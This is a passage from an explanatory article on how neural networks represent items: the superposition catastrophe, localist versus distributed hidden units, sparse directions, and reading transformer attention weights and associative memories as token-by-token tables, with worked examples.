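| cat and dog | 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 0 0 |
| eat and run | 1 1 1 1 | 0 0 1 1 |

In the distributed code, each word has its own pattern, but the patterns for cat and dog add up to the same total as those for eat and run, so no later layer can distinguish the two pairs. Psychologists call this the superposition catastrophe. Martin (2021), in *Selectivity in Neural Networks*, illustrates it with Frank Rosenblatt's 1961 example of a network with one unit each for "triangle", "square", "upper" and "lower". All four units are active whether the triangle is above or below the square, the same problem as in Thorpe's semi-local code.

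Some distributed codes avoid the ambiguity, as a localist code does. The four distributed patterns in the table span only three dimensions, because cat plus dog equals eat plus run. If the patterns are linearly independent, every set of words has a different total. The patterns in the rotated one-hot code from the first section are linearly independent. Their total is (1, 0, 1, 0) for cat and dog and (1, 0, −1, 0) for eat and run, even though every word's pattern uses every unit. A network with enough hidden units could therefore hold several items without dedicating a unit to any of them.

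### Memory for letters and syllables

Botvinick and Plaut (2006), in *Short-term memory for serial order*, trained a recurrent network to take in a list of letters one at a time and then reproduce it in order. Each letter had its own input unit and output unit, and the network had 200 hidden units. They found a distributed code in the hidden layer and accepted that its blends could be ambiguous. In their account, the network learned to resolve this ambiguity by favouring the most likely sequence given its training.

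Such a bias should make unfamiliar items harder to recall, but a network with one unit per letter can't be tested fairly on a new letter, because that letter's input unit would have untrained weights, like the unit for Elman's "zog". *A fundamental limitation of the conjunctive codes learned in PDP models* (Bowers, Damian and Davis, 2009) therefore used a version in which each letter was a random pattern of five active units out of 26. After training on 25 letters, the network recalled more than half of the lists of six familiar letters, but it almost always failed when a list contained a new letter.

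Botvinick and Plaut replied in 2009 with a network that recalled syllables. Each syllable activated three input units, one from each of three groups of ten. They trained the network on 999 of the 1,000 possible syllables, and it could also recall the missing one. Bowers and his co-workers got a similar result after training on 500 of 600 syllables. These tests were easier in one respect, because a new syllable combines familiar parts, while a new letter in the 2009 letter network was an unfamiliar pattern.

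These results did not show what kind of hidden code the successful networks used. In *Neural networks learn highly selective representations*, Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2014) examined single hidden units in a network that received several words and then had to activate all of them together at the output, in no particular order. They found units for individual letters and for individual words, and there were more of these units when the network had to hold more words.

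According to Martin, that study varied how the input represented words, from one unit per word to one unit per letter to denser codes. *Superposition Catastrophe*, a reader's notes on the study, records that distributed letter codes produced no selective hidden units when ambiguity was impossible. That would suggest the number of words held at once mattered, but the notes are secondhand and give no figures.

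### Thirty words or three hundred

The most detailed simulations are in Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015), *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information*. Each word had an opening consonant, a vowel and a closing consonant, as in "kit". With ten options for each position, the network needed 30 input units to represent 1,000 words. It also had 200 hidden units and 30 output units, plus one more input unit and one more output unit for the end of a list.

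The researchers trained the network on a vocabulary of 30 or 300 words, presented either alone or in lists of up to nine. They trained each list network until it recalled half of all lists of six familiar words, which took 3 million trials with the small vocabulary and 15 million with the large one.

They then recorded every hidden unit's response to each of the 1,000 words. A unit's selectivity for a letter such as k is the lowest activation produced by any word with k, minus the highest activation produced by any word without it:

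$$s_k=\min_{w\text{ with }k}a(w)\;-\max_{w\text{ without }k}a(w)$$

A unit that is fully on for every word with k and off for all others scores 1. The measure is strict, since one exceptional word can close the gap. (Units that switch off for a letter get a negative score from the reverse comparison.)

| Training | Vocabulary | Recall of new words | Units with selectivity above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
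| Single words | 30 | 81% | 0 |
| Single words | 300 | 100% | 0 |
| Lists | 30 | Almost none | 0 |
| Lists | 300 | Nearly as good as for familiar words | 14 |

The figures for single words are from networks trained for a million trials. All four networks had the same localist input, but only one developed clearly selective hidden units, so a localist input is not enough to make hidden units localist.

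The small vocabulary alone doesn't explain the failure on new words either, because the network trained on the same 30 words one at a time recalled most new words. Bowers and colleagues argue that a network can resolve ambiguous lists from a small vocabulary by guessing familiar words, which ruins its recall of new ones. With 300 words, too many combinations fit the same blend for guessing to work. In their view, the network then has to represent letters separately, which also lets it recall new letter combinations.

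Further checks support part of this account. When the researchers repeated all simulations five times, selective units appeared only with lists from the large vocabulary, with an average of 12.4 units above 0.5. Making the single-word task harder did not produce selective units. A network with only 10 hidden units needed 10 million trials to learn 300 single words and still had no unit above 0.5.

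The researchers also retrained earlier models. They found no hidden units above 0.5 in the original 2006 letter model or in the 2009 network that failed on new letters. They found 18 in Botvinick and Plaut's syllable network and 12 in the network trained on 500 syllables.

Those comparisons vary both the input representation and the vocabulary size, though. The network that failed had distributed letter inputs and a vocabulary of 25 letters, while those that succeeded had localist inputs and at least 300 words or syllables. Testing a network with distributed inputs and a large vocabulary would help separate the two effects. It would also show whether a network can form a unit for k when the designer hasn't provided one at the input.

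The number of active units does not fully explain why selective units appeared. For a typical word, 20% of hidden units had an activation above 0.5 in the network trained on lists from the small vocabulary, compared with 14% in the network trained on lists from the large vocabulary. This difference is small, yet only the large-vocabulary network had units that clearly stood for letters.

### What happens when a selective unit is removed

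Bowers and colleagues took the network trained on lists from the large vocabulary, removed selective units one at a time, and tested its recall of single words. If a unit is necessary for a letter, removing it should make the network fail to recall words with that letter but still recall all others. When the removed unit switched on for its letter, the network recalled words without that letter almost every time. Its recall of words with the letter varied widely.

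| Unit | Letter | Selectivity | Words with the letter that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 155 | i | 0.99 | 0% |
| 152 | i | 0.42 | 100% |
| 56 | x | 0.86 | 0% |
| 18 | k | 0.73 | 33% |
| 66 | w | 0.38 | 74% |

Someone looking for "the i unit" would choose unit 155, but removing it did no harm. Bowers and colleagues suggest that unit 152 acted as a backup. Unit 155 did not back up unit 152, because removing unit 152 made the network fail on every word containing i. Unit 56 was the only selective unit for x, so the network must also have represented x in some other way.

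On average, removing a unit that switched on for a letter made the network fail on about 25% of the words with that letter. That is a large effect for one unit out of 200, and it shows that the network relied on some of these units. But a unit's selectivity poorly predicted whether the network relied on it.

Each of four units switched off for one letter and on for the others. When the researchers removed the unit that switched off for v, the network failed on 97% of the words without v. They concluded that these units mostly contributed to a distributed code for the other letters, so a unit that singles out one letter may not represent that letter.

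Martin's thesis, from the same university, casts doubt on the explanation for the selective units. When Martin tried to reproduce the 2014 result, a greater risk of ambiguity did not increase the number of highly selective units. Across other networks, a unit's selectivity for a class was only weakly associated with its importance for that class. One small network sorted artificial patterns into ten classes without error, although four of the classes had no unit that responded most selectively to them. The network recognized those four from combinations of units that responded more selectively to other classes.

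The selective letter units in the 2015 network are well documented. It is less certain that the superposition catastrophe caused them, since a network could also avoid ambiguity with independent distributed patterns.

### Selective units without a memory task

Localist units can also form in networks without localist inputs or lists to remember. In *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018) trained networks with one hidden layer to sort patterns of 500 bits into ten classes. Each class had a block of 50 bits that was always on, and the other bits were partly random. No input bit was meant to identify a class by itself.

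All the networks learned the task perfectly, and usually 0 to 10% of their hidden units responded selectively to one class. Gale and colleagues counted any unit with a selectivity above 0.05 as selective, a much lower threshold than the 0.5 used for the letter units.

The number of selective units depended on several choices:

- Randomly switching off bits in the shared block reduced it, and at a rate of about 40% there were none left.
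- Replacing a distributed output code with a one-hot output sharply reduced it.
- Dropout, which randomly disables hidden units during training, raised the average from 18 units without dropout to 74 when it disabled 90% of them. At the more usual rate of 20%, the average was slightly lower, at 16.

Gale and colleagues expected that a one-hot output might encourage localist hidden units, but it discouraged them. They suggest that localist hidden units are less necessary when the output units are already localist. They also expected few selective units in the layer just before a one-hot output. Their networks were small and their data artificial, so this is only a prediction for large models.

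Whether single units can be read also depends on the type of hidden unit. *Parallel Distributed Processing Theory in the Age of Deep Networks* (Bowers, 2017) describes experiments by Berkeley and colleagues in which networks formed some localist units when each hidden unit responded most strongly to a middle range of input, but none when the units had the usual S-shaped response. Readable single units may therefore reflect the designer's choice of nonlinearity as well as the structure of the task.

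### The dispute over localist codes

Psychologists have argued about such units for decades, partly because they disagree about what "localist" requires. Page calls a model of word recognition localist if every familiar word has at least one unit that responds most strongly to it. That unit may respond more weakly to similar words, and several units may stand for the same word. He objects only to the view that models should never contain localist units for things like words or faces, not to distributed codes in general.

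Page uses this definition to reinterpret brain recordings. In 1996, Abbott, Rolls and Tovee reported that the number of faces they could distinguish from the activity of monkey neurons grew exponentially with the number of neurons, and concluded that the code was distributed. Page replies that a cell for his great-aunt would also respond fairly strongly to his grandmother, who looked like her, and hardly at all to a wrestler. The cell would therefore help an observer tell the grandmother from the wrestler, even though it represents neither. He reproduced the pattern in the recordings with a simulated network designed to be localist.

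Bowers argues more broadly that selective neurons in the brain and selective units in artificial networks both undermine the claim that knowledge is always distributed. Supporters of distributed codes often say that networks learn useful representations through training instead of having a designer stipulate them. By the same reasoning, Bowers says, localist units that emerge from training must have computational advantages in some conditions.

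Plaut and McClelland answered an earlier version of this argument in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* (2010). They belong to the parallel distributed processing (PDP) tradition, which grew out of the work of Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart. They deny that PDP requires every unit to respond to many unrelated things. In their view, training might produce units of any kind, depending on the task.

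They also object that showing a neuron responds to only one thing would require testing it on everything. They cite a study in which one neuron out of 850 responded strongly to one of 27 faces. That neuron might also respond to faces that weren't tested, or to a feature that only one of the 27 happened to have. Another group estimated that a typical neuron in the human medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, responds to between 50 and 150 objects.

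Plaut and McClelland also separate activity from knowledge. Many units may be active for the word "time" while the knowledge that "time" is a word is stored in the connections of a single unit. Researchers can detect this by removing the unit, but not by recording activity. Plaut and McClelland consider the central problem to be deciding what counts as one thing. A code is localist only relative to a chosen set of things, so a layer with one unit per letter is localist for letters and distributed for words. They argue that a localist theory has to specify this set, and that Bowers had not done so beyond proposing a dedicated unit, or set of units, for each familiar thing.

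Artificial networks make some of these problems easier. Bowers and colleagues could test all 1,000 possible words and remove any unit. But they tested the words one at a time, after training the network on lists, so the recordings don't show whether the unit for k responds as clearly when the network is holding six words. The designer had chosen letters as the input units, so letters were also the obvious thing to look for in the hidden layer. A unit that follows no single letter might still follow something the researchers didn't think to test.

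### The same token at different ages

Memory also changes how a recurrent network represents a token from one step to the next. Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal superposition and feature geometry of RNNs under memory demands*, studied networks that had to reproduce their inputs after a delay. Without the nonlinearity and the bias, the update rule for the hidden state gives

$$h_t=W_xx_t+W_hW_xx_{t-1}+W_h^2W_xx_{t-2}+\dots$$

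Token $i$, with input column $c_i$, contributes $c_i$ to the hidden state when it arrives, $W_hc_i$ one step later and $W_h^2c_i$ the step after that. If the output depends on when the token occurred, the network has to keep these directions distinct. Sharma and colleagues call the overlap between them temporal superposition.

For example, suppose $W_h$ rotates a two-dimensional state by 90 degrees and halves its length, and the column for "cat" is (1, 0). The word then contributes (1, 0) to the state at first, (0, 0.5) one step later and (−0.25, 0) two steps later. Its contribution to the first unit is positive, then zero, then negative. Someone who looked only at that unit might conclude that the network had lost the word after one step, although the second unit still carried information about it.

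With a delay of $k$ steps, a network that remembers $d$ different features has to keep track of $d(k+1)$ combinations of feature and age. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports how many features the small networks in this work kept in a two-dimensional state:

| Delay | Features kept | Feature-age combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
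| 3 | 1 | 4 |

With no delay, the five features form the pentagon that Elhage and colleagues found in networks without memory. As the delay grows, the network tends to keep a feature for the whole period or drop it altogether, instead of keeping every feature for part of the time.

Networks must also discard inputs that no longer matter. Old inputs fade gradually in a linear network, but a nonlinear one can remove them abruptly, for example by moving them into a region where the units' output is zero, as *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes. Sharma and colleagues found that networks switch between a dense regime, in which they behave almost linearly, and a sparse regime, in which they use a region free of interference.

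A network can also protect a memory by moving it. *Recurrent neural network models for working memory of continuous variables* (2021) describes networks trained to remember the angles of two lines shown one after the other. While the networks took in the second angle, they moved the first into a different subspace and stored the two in orthogonal subspaces. This keeps the two items distinct without a separate unit for every possible angle. The result covers only one task with two items, but it is a counterexample to any claim that a recurrent network must become localist to hold more than one item.

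### From units to sparse directions

When single units are hard to read, an inspector can look for readable directions instead. In the rotated one-hot code, for example, the dot product of a word's vector with ½(1, −1, 1, −1) is 1 for dog and 0 for the other three words. This code has as many dimensions as words, so superposition cannot be why its units are hard to read. The LessWrong post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* makes the same point about neurons that respond to several unrelated things. The features may be perpendicular to one another but not line up with the neurons.

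In a real network nobody knows the useful directions in advance. A common approach is dictionary learning, which searches for a set of directions $d_1,d_2,\dots$ such that each hidden state is approximately a sum of a few of them:

$$h\approx\sum_i z_id_i,\qquad\text{with most }z_i\text{ equal or close to }0$$

Each direction is usually a pattern over many units, but only a few directions are active at a time. There can be more directions than units, so this method can also describe features in superposition. Sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to reconstruct hidden states from a few active directions, are a popular version of this method for language models.

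*Local vs distributed representations* (2024), the largest human comparison in these sources, tested 560 people on ResNet50, an image recognition network. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or a sparse direction and nine that activated it weakly. They then chose which of two new images belonged with the first group. They chose correctly more often for directions than for neurons, and the advantage was greatest in the deepest layers.

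In one version of the experiment, the researchers matched the two groups of images by category as far as possible, so that participants couldn't succeed just by noticing that only one group contained monkeys. Setting a direction to zero also reduced the network's score for its answer more than setting a neuron to zero did, which is evidence that the network used these directions.

The way the researchers chose directions probably made the directions easier to understand. For each of 80 neurons, they took the 300 images that activated it most, decomposed the network's activations for those images, and compared the neuron with the direction that was most often the strongest. Weaker directions could be much harder to understand. Participants also saw only images near the extremes of activation, so the results provide little evidence about what a moderate activation means.

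For language models, the same paper cites a 2023 comparison by Bricken and colleagues, in which one author rated 162 features. Sparse directions were again substantially easier to interpret than neurons. But ratings from one person who helped develop the method are weaker evidence than ratings from hundreds of outside participants.

A readable direction may also reflect only the input, rather than anything the network has learned. In the untrained toy network used earlier to illustrate Plate's warning, each hidden state was the sum of a random vector for the current word and half of another random vector for the previous word. A dictionary with one direction for each of these vectors would reconstruct every state exactly, using two directions at a time. One direction would stand for "the current word is cat" and another for "the previous word was eat", even though the network had no training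 from which to learn either.

One-hot inputs make it easier to spot such directions in a recurrent network. The dot product $d\cdot c_i$ is the amount token $i$ adds along direction $d$ when it arrives. If this product is large only for "cat", the direction may just record that token. If it is large for most nouns but not for verbs, training probably produced the grouping, because random columns would rarely do so.

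## Attention weights read as tables over the vocabulary

The coordinates of a hidden direction usually have no particular meaning, but its dot products with the input columns give one number per token. Researchers can translate an attention head's weights into tokens in the same way. A transformer starts from one-hot tokens and ends with a score for every possible next token, so researchers can multiply out the weights in between to get a table whose rows and columns are labelled with tokens, however distributed the model's internal vectors are.

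### Two tables for each head

Elhage and colleagues derived these tables for small transformers that had attention layers but no feed-forward layers, which in a full model process each position separately. Take a model with one attention layer, and ignore position information and layer normalization. If the rows of $T$ are the one-hot tokens, the first-layer attention scores given earlier are

$$\frac{T\left(EW_QW_K^\top E^\top\right)T^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

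The matrix in brackets is the head's $V \times V$ attention table. Apart from the scaling by $\sqrt{d_h}$, its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the attention score from a position holding token $i$ to one holding token $j$.

Let $A$ be the matrix of attention weights after the softmax. Once the head has averaged the value vectors, another trained matrix, $W_O$, converts the average back to $d$ dimensions for the residual stream, and the output table $U$ turns it into scores for the next token. The head therefore contributes

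$$A\,T\left(EW_VW_OU^\top\right)$$

to the scores. The matrix in brackets is the head's promotion table. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the amount added to the score of token $j$ when the head attends entirely to token $i$. Elhage and colleagues call the two tables the QK and OV circuits.

An entry in either table has a definite meaning, unlike a coordinate of a learned embedding, because any change of axes in the embeddings cancels out in the product.

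The scores for the whole one-layer model are

$$TEU^\top+\sum_h A_hT\left(EW_V^hW_O^hU^\top\right)$$

where $h$ runs over the heads. The first term skips the attention layer and depends only on the current token, so it can only help to predict which token directly follows which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Each head adds patterns of three tokens. An earlier token and the current token determine the attention, and the earlier token determines which next tokens the head promotes.

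### Three tokens in two dimensions

Suppose the vocabulary is cat, dog and eat, with the invented vectors cat = (2, −1), dog = (−1, 2) and eat = (−1, −1). Both dimensions are active for every token. Let the output table be the same as the input table, let $W_VW_O$ be the identity matrix, and let

$$W_QW_K^\top=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

To find the score that cat gives to dog, multiply (2, −1) by this matrix, which gives (1, 2), and take the dot product with (−1, 2). The result is −1 + 4 = 3. The full attention table, before scaling, is:

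| Current token | Score for cat | Score for dog | Score for eat |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| dog | −3 | 0 | 3 |
| eat | 3 | −3 | 0 |

Cat attends mostly to dog, dog to eat, and eat to cat. Because $W_VW_O$ is the identity, the promotion table contains just the dot products of the token vectors:

| Attended token | Effect on cat | Effect on dog | Effect on eat |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 5 | −4 | −1 |
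| dog | −4 | 5 | −1 |
| eat | −1 | −1 | 2 |

Each attended token raises its own next-token score and lowers those of the other tokens, so the head copies the tokens it attends to. In the text "cat dog eat", the attention scores from the last position are 3 for cat, −3 for dog and 0 for eat. Dividing by √2 and applying the softmax gives attention weights of 0.88, 0.01 and 0.11. The head then adds 4.25 to the next-token score for cat and subtracts 3.57 from the score for dog and 0.68 from the score for eat.

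The embeddings in this example also restrict what a head can compute. The three token vectors add up to zero, so the three rows of either table also add up to zero, whatever weights the head learns. An attention head without biases or position information therefore cannot make all three tokens attend more to cat than to dog.

### Testing a head for copying

A copying head is easy to recognize in a table with nine entries, but larger tables need a summary. Elhage and colleagues summarized the promotion table by its eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a weighted mixture of tokens that the table only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scale factor. A positive eigenvalue means attending to the mixture raises the scores of the same mixture.

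The promotion table above has eigenvalues of 9, 3 and 0. The mixture "cat minus dog" has eigenvalue 9 and sets cat against dog, while "cat plus dog minus twice eat" has eigenvalue 3 and sets both of them against eat. In a real model, the opposing groups might be singular and plural words. The equal mixture of all three tokens has eigenvalue 0 because their vectors sum to zero.

In a one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads had mostly positive eigenvalues and so counted as copying heads. The researchers reached the same conclusion by inspecting the tables. Random weights would give about as many positive as negative eigenvalues, with many complex ones, and the model's eigenvalues followed that pattern before training. The copying therefore came from training and not from the way the tables are built.

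The test can still mislead for individual tokens. Consider this invented promotion table for two tokens:

$$\begin{pmatrix}-1&2\\-3&4\end{pmatrix}$$

A table of how attending to each token changes each token's output score can have only positive eigenvalues even if some tokens lower their own scores. In one example with a two-token vocabulary, the eigenvalues are 1 and 2, yet attending to the first token lowers that token's own score by 1. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal, so positive eigenvalues guarantee only that tokens raise their own scores on average. Two other ways to test for copying are to check the diagonal entries and to count how often a token raises its own score more than any other token's.

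Some heads copy a word even when its two occurrences are tokenized differently. Many tokenizers store " Ralph" with its leading space as one token but split "Ralph" without the space into "R" and "alph". Elhage and colleagues found heads that attend from "R" to an earlier " Ralph" and then promote "alph". Testing only for identical tokens would miss this kind of copying.

### Billions of entries with limited freedom

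For GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries. These entries are far from independent. Each head projects its input to $d_h$ dimensions, so neither table can have a rank above $d_h$, which was typically 64 in the models that Elhage and colleagues studied. The attention table is the product of $EW_Q$ and the transpose of $EW_K$, which together have only about 6.4 million entries.

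The low rank also makes the copying test practical to compute. The products $PQ$ and $QP$ have the same nonzero eigenvalues, so the promotion table shares its nonzero eigenvalues with the 64 × 64 matrix $W_OU^\top EW_V$. In the three-token example, the corresponding matrix has rows (6, −3) and (−3, 6), and its eigenvalues are 9 and 3, as before.

A head of rank 64 can't copy 50,257 tokens independently, so it has to raise the scores of some other tokens along with the attended one. Elhage and colleagues found that copying heads also raise the scores of similar tokens, though by less.

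Splitting a head's work into two tables can also cause errors. Suppose a head helps to predict both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its attention table makes "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and its promotion table makes "keep" promote "mind" and "bay". The same head must then also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues found many such errors by reading the weights, and these errors would be hard to explain from the model's outputs alone.

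Attention scores are comparable only within a row, because the softmax normalizes the scores for one current token at a time, so adding the same number to a whole row changes nothing. An entry near zero doesn't show that the model lacks an association, since another head may supply it. Some entries would also be large by chance. The largest of 2.5 billion independent draws from a normal distribution would typically be about six standard deviations above the mean, so an untrained copy of the model is a useful comparison here too.

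### Weights as associative memories

Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, made weights readable by giving tokens and positions random embeddings and freezing them during training. Since these embeddings contained no associations between tokens, any association the model learned had to be in the matrices between them.

They treat such a matrix as an associative memory, which stores pairs of vectors. Let $u_i$ be the input vector for token $i$ and $v_j$ the output vector for token $j$. The outer product $v_ju_i^\top$ is a matrix that turns $u_i$ into $v_j$ if $u_i$ has length 1. A memory adds up many of these:

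$$W=\sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}\,v_ju_i^\top$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the strength of the association. Multiplying from both sides reads one association:

$$v_j^\top Wu_i\approx\alpha_{ij}$$

Each reading is one entry of a vocabulary table, and computing $UWE^\top$ gives all of them at once.

Training produces a sum of outer products when a single matrix connects frozen input and output vectors. Each training example adds multiples of outer products between its input vector and the output vectors, strengthening the correct next token and weakening the others. But any matrix can be written as such a sum if the token vectors span the space, so the evidence of memory is that the readings are highest for the correct pairs, rather than the form itself.

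The approximation sign is there because random vectors are only nearly perpendicular. Suppose a matrix stores $N$ one-to-one pairs, each with strength 1. Reading pair $i$ gives

$$v_i^\top Wu_i=1+\sum_{k\ne i}(v_i\cdot v_k)(u_k\cdot u_i)$$

for vectors of length 1. Each dot product has a typical size of $1/\sqrt d$, so each term in the sum has a typical size of $1/d$. There are about $N$ terms with random signs, so they add up to

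$$\sqrt N\times\frac1d=\frac{\sqrt N}{d}$$

For 10,000 pairs in 1,000 dimensions, the interference is $100/1{,}000=0.1$, much smaller than the correct value of 1. For a wrong pair, the interference is slightly higher, 0.11, because two of the terms each contain only one small dot product. A single linear unit storing 10,000 values of +1 or −1 in the same number of dimensions would have an error of about 3.2. The matrix has a smaller error because the random overlaps on the two sides multiply.

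With one-hot vectors, the interference is zero and every $\alpha_{ij}$ is one entry of $W$, but $W$ needs as many rows and columns as there are tokens in the vocabulary.

A prediction is right only if the correct score beats the largest wrong score, not just a typical one. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (Barnfield, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the largest wrong score as about $\sqrt{2N\log N}/d$, which is 0.43 in the example. In a model with $d = 768$ dimensions and $N = 50{,}257$ one-to-one pairs, it would be about 1.36, higher than the correct score of 1.

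Other matrices can store more pairs than the plain sum. Barnfield and colleagues proved that, for large $N$ and random vectors, some matrix gets every pair right if $d^2$ is above $2N\log N$, and none does if it is below. They also show that the plain sum succeeds when $d^2$ exceeds $8N\log N$. The model with 768 dimensions is below even the lower limit, so it would need learned vectors, several matrices or nonlinear layers to store that many pairs exactly.

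Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, studied how the best matrix outperforms the plain sum. The best matrix raises each correct score just above the highest competing score instead of making it as large as possible. A modest score can therefore still be the highest, so an inspector should compare it with the competing scores for the same input.

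They also calculated the effect of limited rank, which matters for attention heads. The largest possible value of $N\log N/d^2$ falls from 0.50 at full rank to 0.46 at half rank and 0.31 at a quarter. Halving the rank therefore reduces capacity relatively little.

### What the frozen model learned first

Bietti and colleagues used these readings to follow the formation of an induction head, a mechanism that continues repeated patterns. If a text contains "a b" and later another "a", an induction head predicts "b". This takes two attention layers:

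1. At the position of "b", a head in the first layer attends to the previous position and copies in information about "a".
2. At the later "a", a head in the second layer looks for a position with a copied "a". It finds "b" and promotes it as the next token.

The sequences were generated from the character frequencies of Shakespeare's text, with 65 different characters. In each sequence, a few trigger characters were always followed by particular characters chosen for that sequence. A model could predict the character after a trigger only by looking back at an earlier example. An ordinary two-layer transformer predicted these characters with over 99% accuracy when the triggers stayed the same across sequences and 95% when they varied. A one-layer model reached about 55%.

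They then switched to a simplified model with 128 dimensions, in which the embeddings and some other matrices were frozen. For each trained matrix, they worked out which input-output pairs it should store and measured how often the correct output scored highest.

When all the parts trained together, the network learned general character-pair frequencies first and the induction head later. To find the order within the induction head, the researchers froze some matrices for the first 300 steps. The attention matrices learned nothing until the second layer's output matrix had learned to turn an attended character into a prediction of that character. The output matrix could learn this by itself, even while attention was spread almost evenly over the text. The second layer's attention matrix then learned more easily than the first layer's. The induction head therefore developed from the output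 backwards, although its parts worked best when they trained together.

The readings also showed that the network learned unevenly. Associations for rarer trigger characters, such as capital letters, tended to be weaker. The first layer learned to link early positions to their predecessors much sooner than late positions, probably because the first example of a trigger usually comes early in a sequence.

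Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, traced the weakness at late positions to how the model represented position. In their analysis, when each position has its own vector, the link to the previous position weakens as the sequence gets longer. When the vectors represent relative distances, such as "one step back", the link does not depend on the position. But that link involves the token vectors, so it fails for tokens outside the training data, while separate position vectors still work for those tokens.

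Bietti and colleagues got similar readings from a model with trained embeddings, a nonlinear feed-forward layer and layer normalization, so the main result did not depend on freezing the embeddings. Inspection was harder with four heads per layer. One head still did most of the copying from the previous position, but several heads shared the second step, so no single matrix held the whole association. The vocabulary was smaller than the number of dimensions, which kept interference low.

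### Appending outputs instead of adding them

One-hot vectors become ambiguous when a transformer adds its layers' outputs together. If an attention head copies "cat" from an earlier position into the residual stream, a 1 in the entry for "cat" could mean that the current token is "cat" or that the head found "cat" elsewhere. A distributed model can use different directions for the two meanings, but anyone inspecting the model first has to find those directions.

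The disentangled transformer gives every output its own entries in the vector. In *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024) start with a one-hot vector for the token followed by a one-hot vector for its position, then append each head's output instead of adding it. The idea comes from Friedman and colleagues, who used it in Transformer Programs, networks that can be converted into readable code.

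If the vector has $d_{\ell-1}$ entries before a layer with $m$ heads, it has

$$d_\ell=(1+m)\,d_{\ell-1}$$

entries after it. With 10 tokens, 20 positions and one head per layer, the vector grows from 30 entries to 60 and then 120. With 50,257 tokens, 2,048 positions and 12 heads per layer, it would have 52,305 entries at first and about 8.8 million after two layers. Nichani and colleagues proved that this design can compute the same functions as an ordinary attention-only transformer, but its size makes it a tool for small models and theory.

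The tests used sequences in which each position depended on at most one earlier position. The pattern of dependence was the same in every sequence, but the probabilities linking a token to the one it depended on changed from sequence to sequence. A model therefore had to learn the pattern in training and estimate the probabilities from each new sequence.

The solution learned by a two-layer model could be read from three blocks of its weights, while the other weights stayed small. In the first layer, the block linking positions to positions matched the hidden pattern of dependence. In the second layer, the block comparing the current token with tokens copied by the first layer was close to an identity matrix, so attention favored exact matches. Another identity block passed the tokens at the matching positions to the output.

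Nichani and colleagues also proved why the first block forms. The gradient is largest for the pair of positions whose tokens carry the most information about each other, which is the pair with a direct link. The proof covers a reduced model in which only two of the blocks are trained, one after the other. The same structure appeared in their experiments, where they trained all the weights.

### Early weights as statistics of the text

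*How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, ICLR 2026) expresses a transformer's weights early in training as statistics of its training text. The model uses one-hot inputs and a residual stream with one entry per vocabulary item, so its attention, value and output matrices can be read directly as tables over the vocabulary.

The output matrix shows how this works. If all weights start at zero, the model gives every token a probability of $1/V$. Each position then adds to the matrix the outer product of its current token's one-hot vector and the prediction error, which is the next token's one-hot vector minus $1/V$ in every entry. Averaged over the text, this gives

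$$B_{ij}=P(i)\,P(j\mid i)-\frac{P(i)}V$$

where $P(i)$ is the frequency of token $i$ and $P(j\mid i)$ is how often $j$ follows it. After one step, the output matrix is $B$ times the learning rate.

For the short text "cat eat dog eat cat", which has four pairs of neighbouring tokens, the entries of $B$ multiplied by 12 are:

| Current token | Next is cat | Next is dog | Next is eat |
|---|---|---|---|
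| cat | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| dog | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| eat | 1 | 1 | −2 |

The columns for cat and dog are identical because the same token precedes both. Im and colleagues measure the similarity between tokens with $B^\top B$, whose entry for two tokens is the dot product of their columns. This entry is 3/144 for cat and dog, and −6/144 for cat and eat. The one-hot vectors did not group cat with dog, so the grouping comes entirely from the text.

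The remaining weights combine these tables with a third, which records how often one token appears anywhere before another. In children's stories, this table links "fish" with "pond" and "lake". The output matrix grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, the value matrices to the square of that number, and the attention matrices to its fourth power. The output matrix therefore develops first, as it did in the induction-head experiments.

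To test the formulas, Im and colleagues trained a three-layer attention-only model on children's stories with a vocabulary of 3,000 words. They compared the weights with the formulas' predictions using the cosine, which is 1 when two matrices are proportional. At a learning rate of 0.005, every cosine stayed above 0.998 for 100 passes through the data, or about 3,200 steps. With these settings, the theorem guarantees a close match for only about five steps. At ten times the learning rate, the cosines were at least 0.9 after 30 passes and above 0.7 after 100.

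That last model was still weak. Its loss had fallen from 8.00, which corresponds to guessing evenly among the 3,000 words, to 5.35, which corresponds to about 210 equally likely words. Removing the predicted part of the output matrix raised the loss to 8.29, and removing it from a value matrix raised the loss to between 6.19 and 6.53, but removing it from an attention matrix raised the loss by at most 0.012. So the formulas described the attention weights well at a stage when the part they predicted had little effect on the model's loss.

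The researchers also tested Pythia-1.4B, a language model with published checkpoints from throughout its training. Because it has distributed embeddings and feed-forward layers, the weights in its later layers cannot be read directly as vocabulary tables. The researchers instead ran each token through the model on its own, recorded its vector at every layer, and built token-by-token tables from these vectors. They compared the correlations in those tables with statistics from 100,000 web texts.

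The agreement was very strong early in training for the token vectors at all layers, and for attention at all layers except the first. It then weakened, starting with the earlier layers. A second collection of web text gave similar results. Word counts may therefore be enough to explain why an early checkpoint associates "bird" with "flew". Later associations are harder to predict from these statistics.

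### Where the tables stop working

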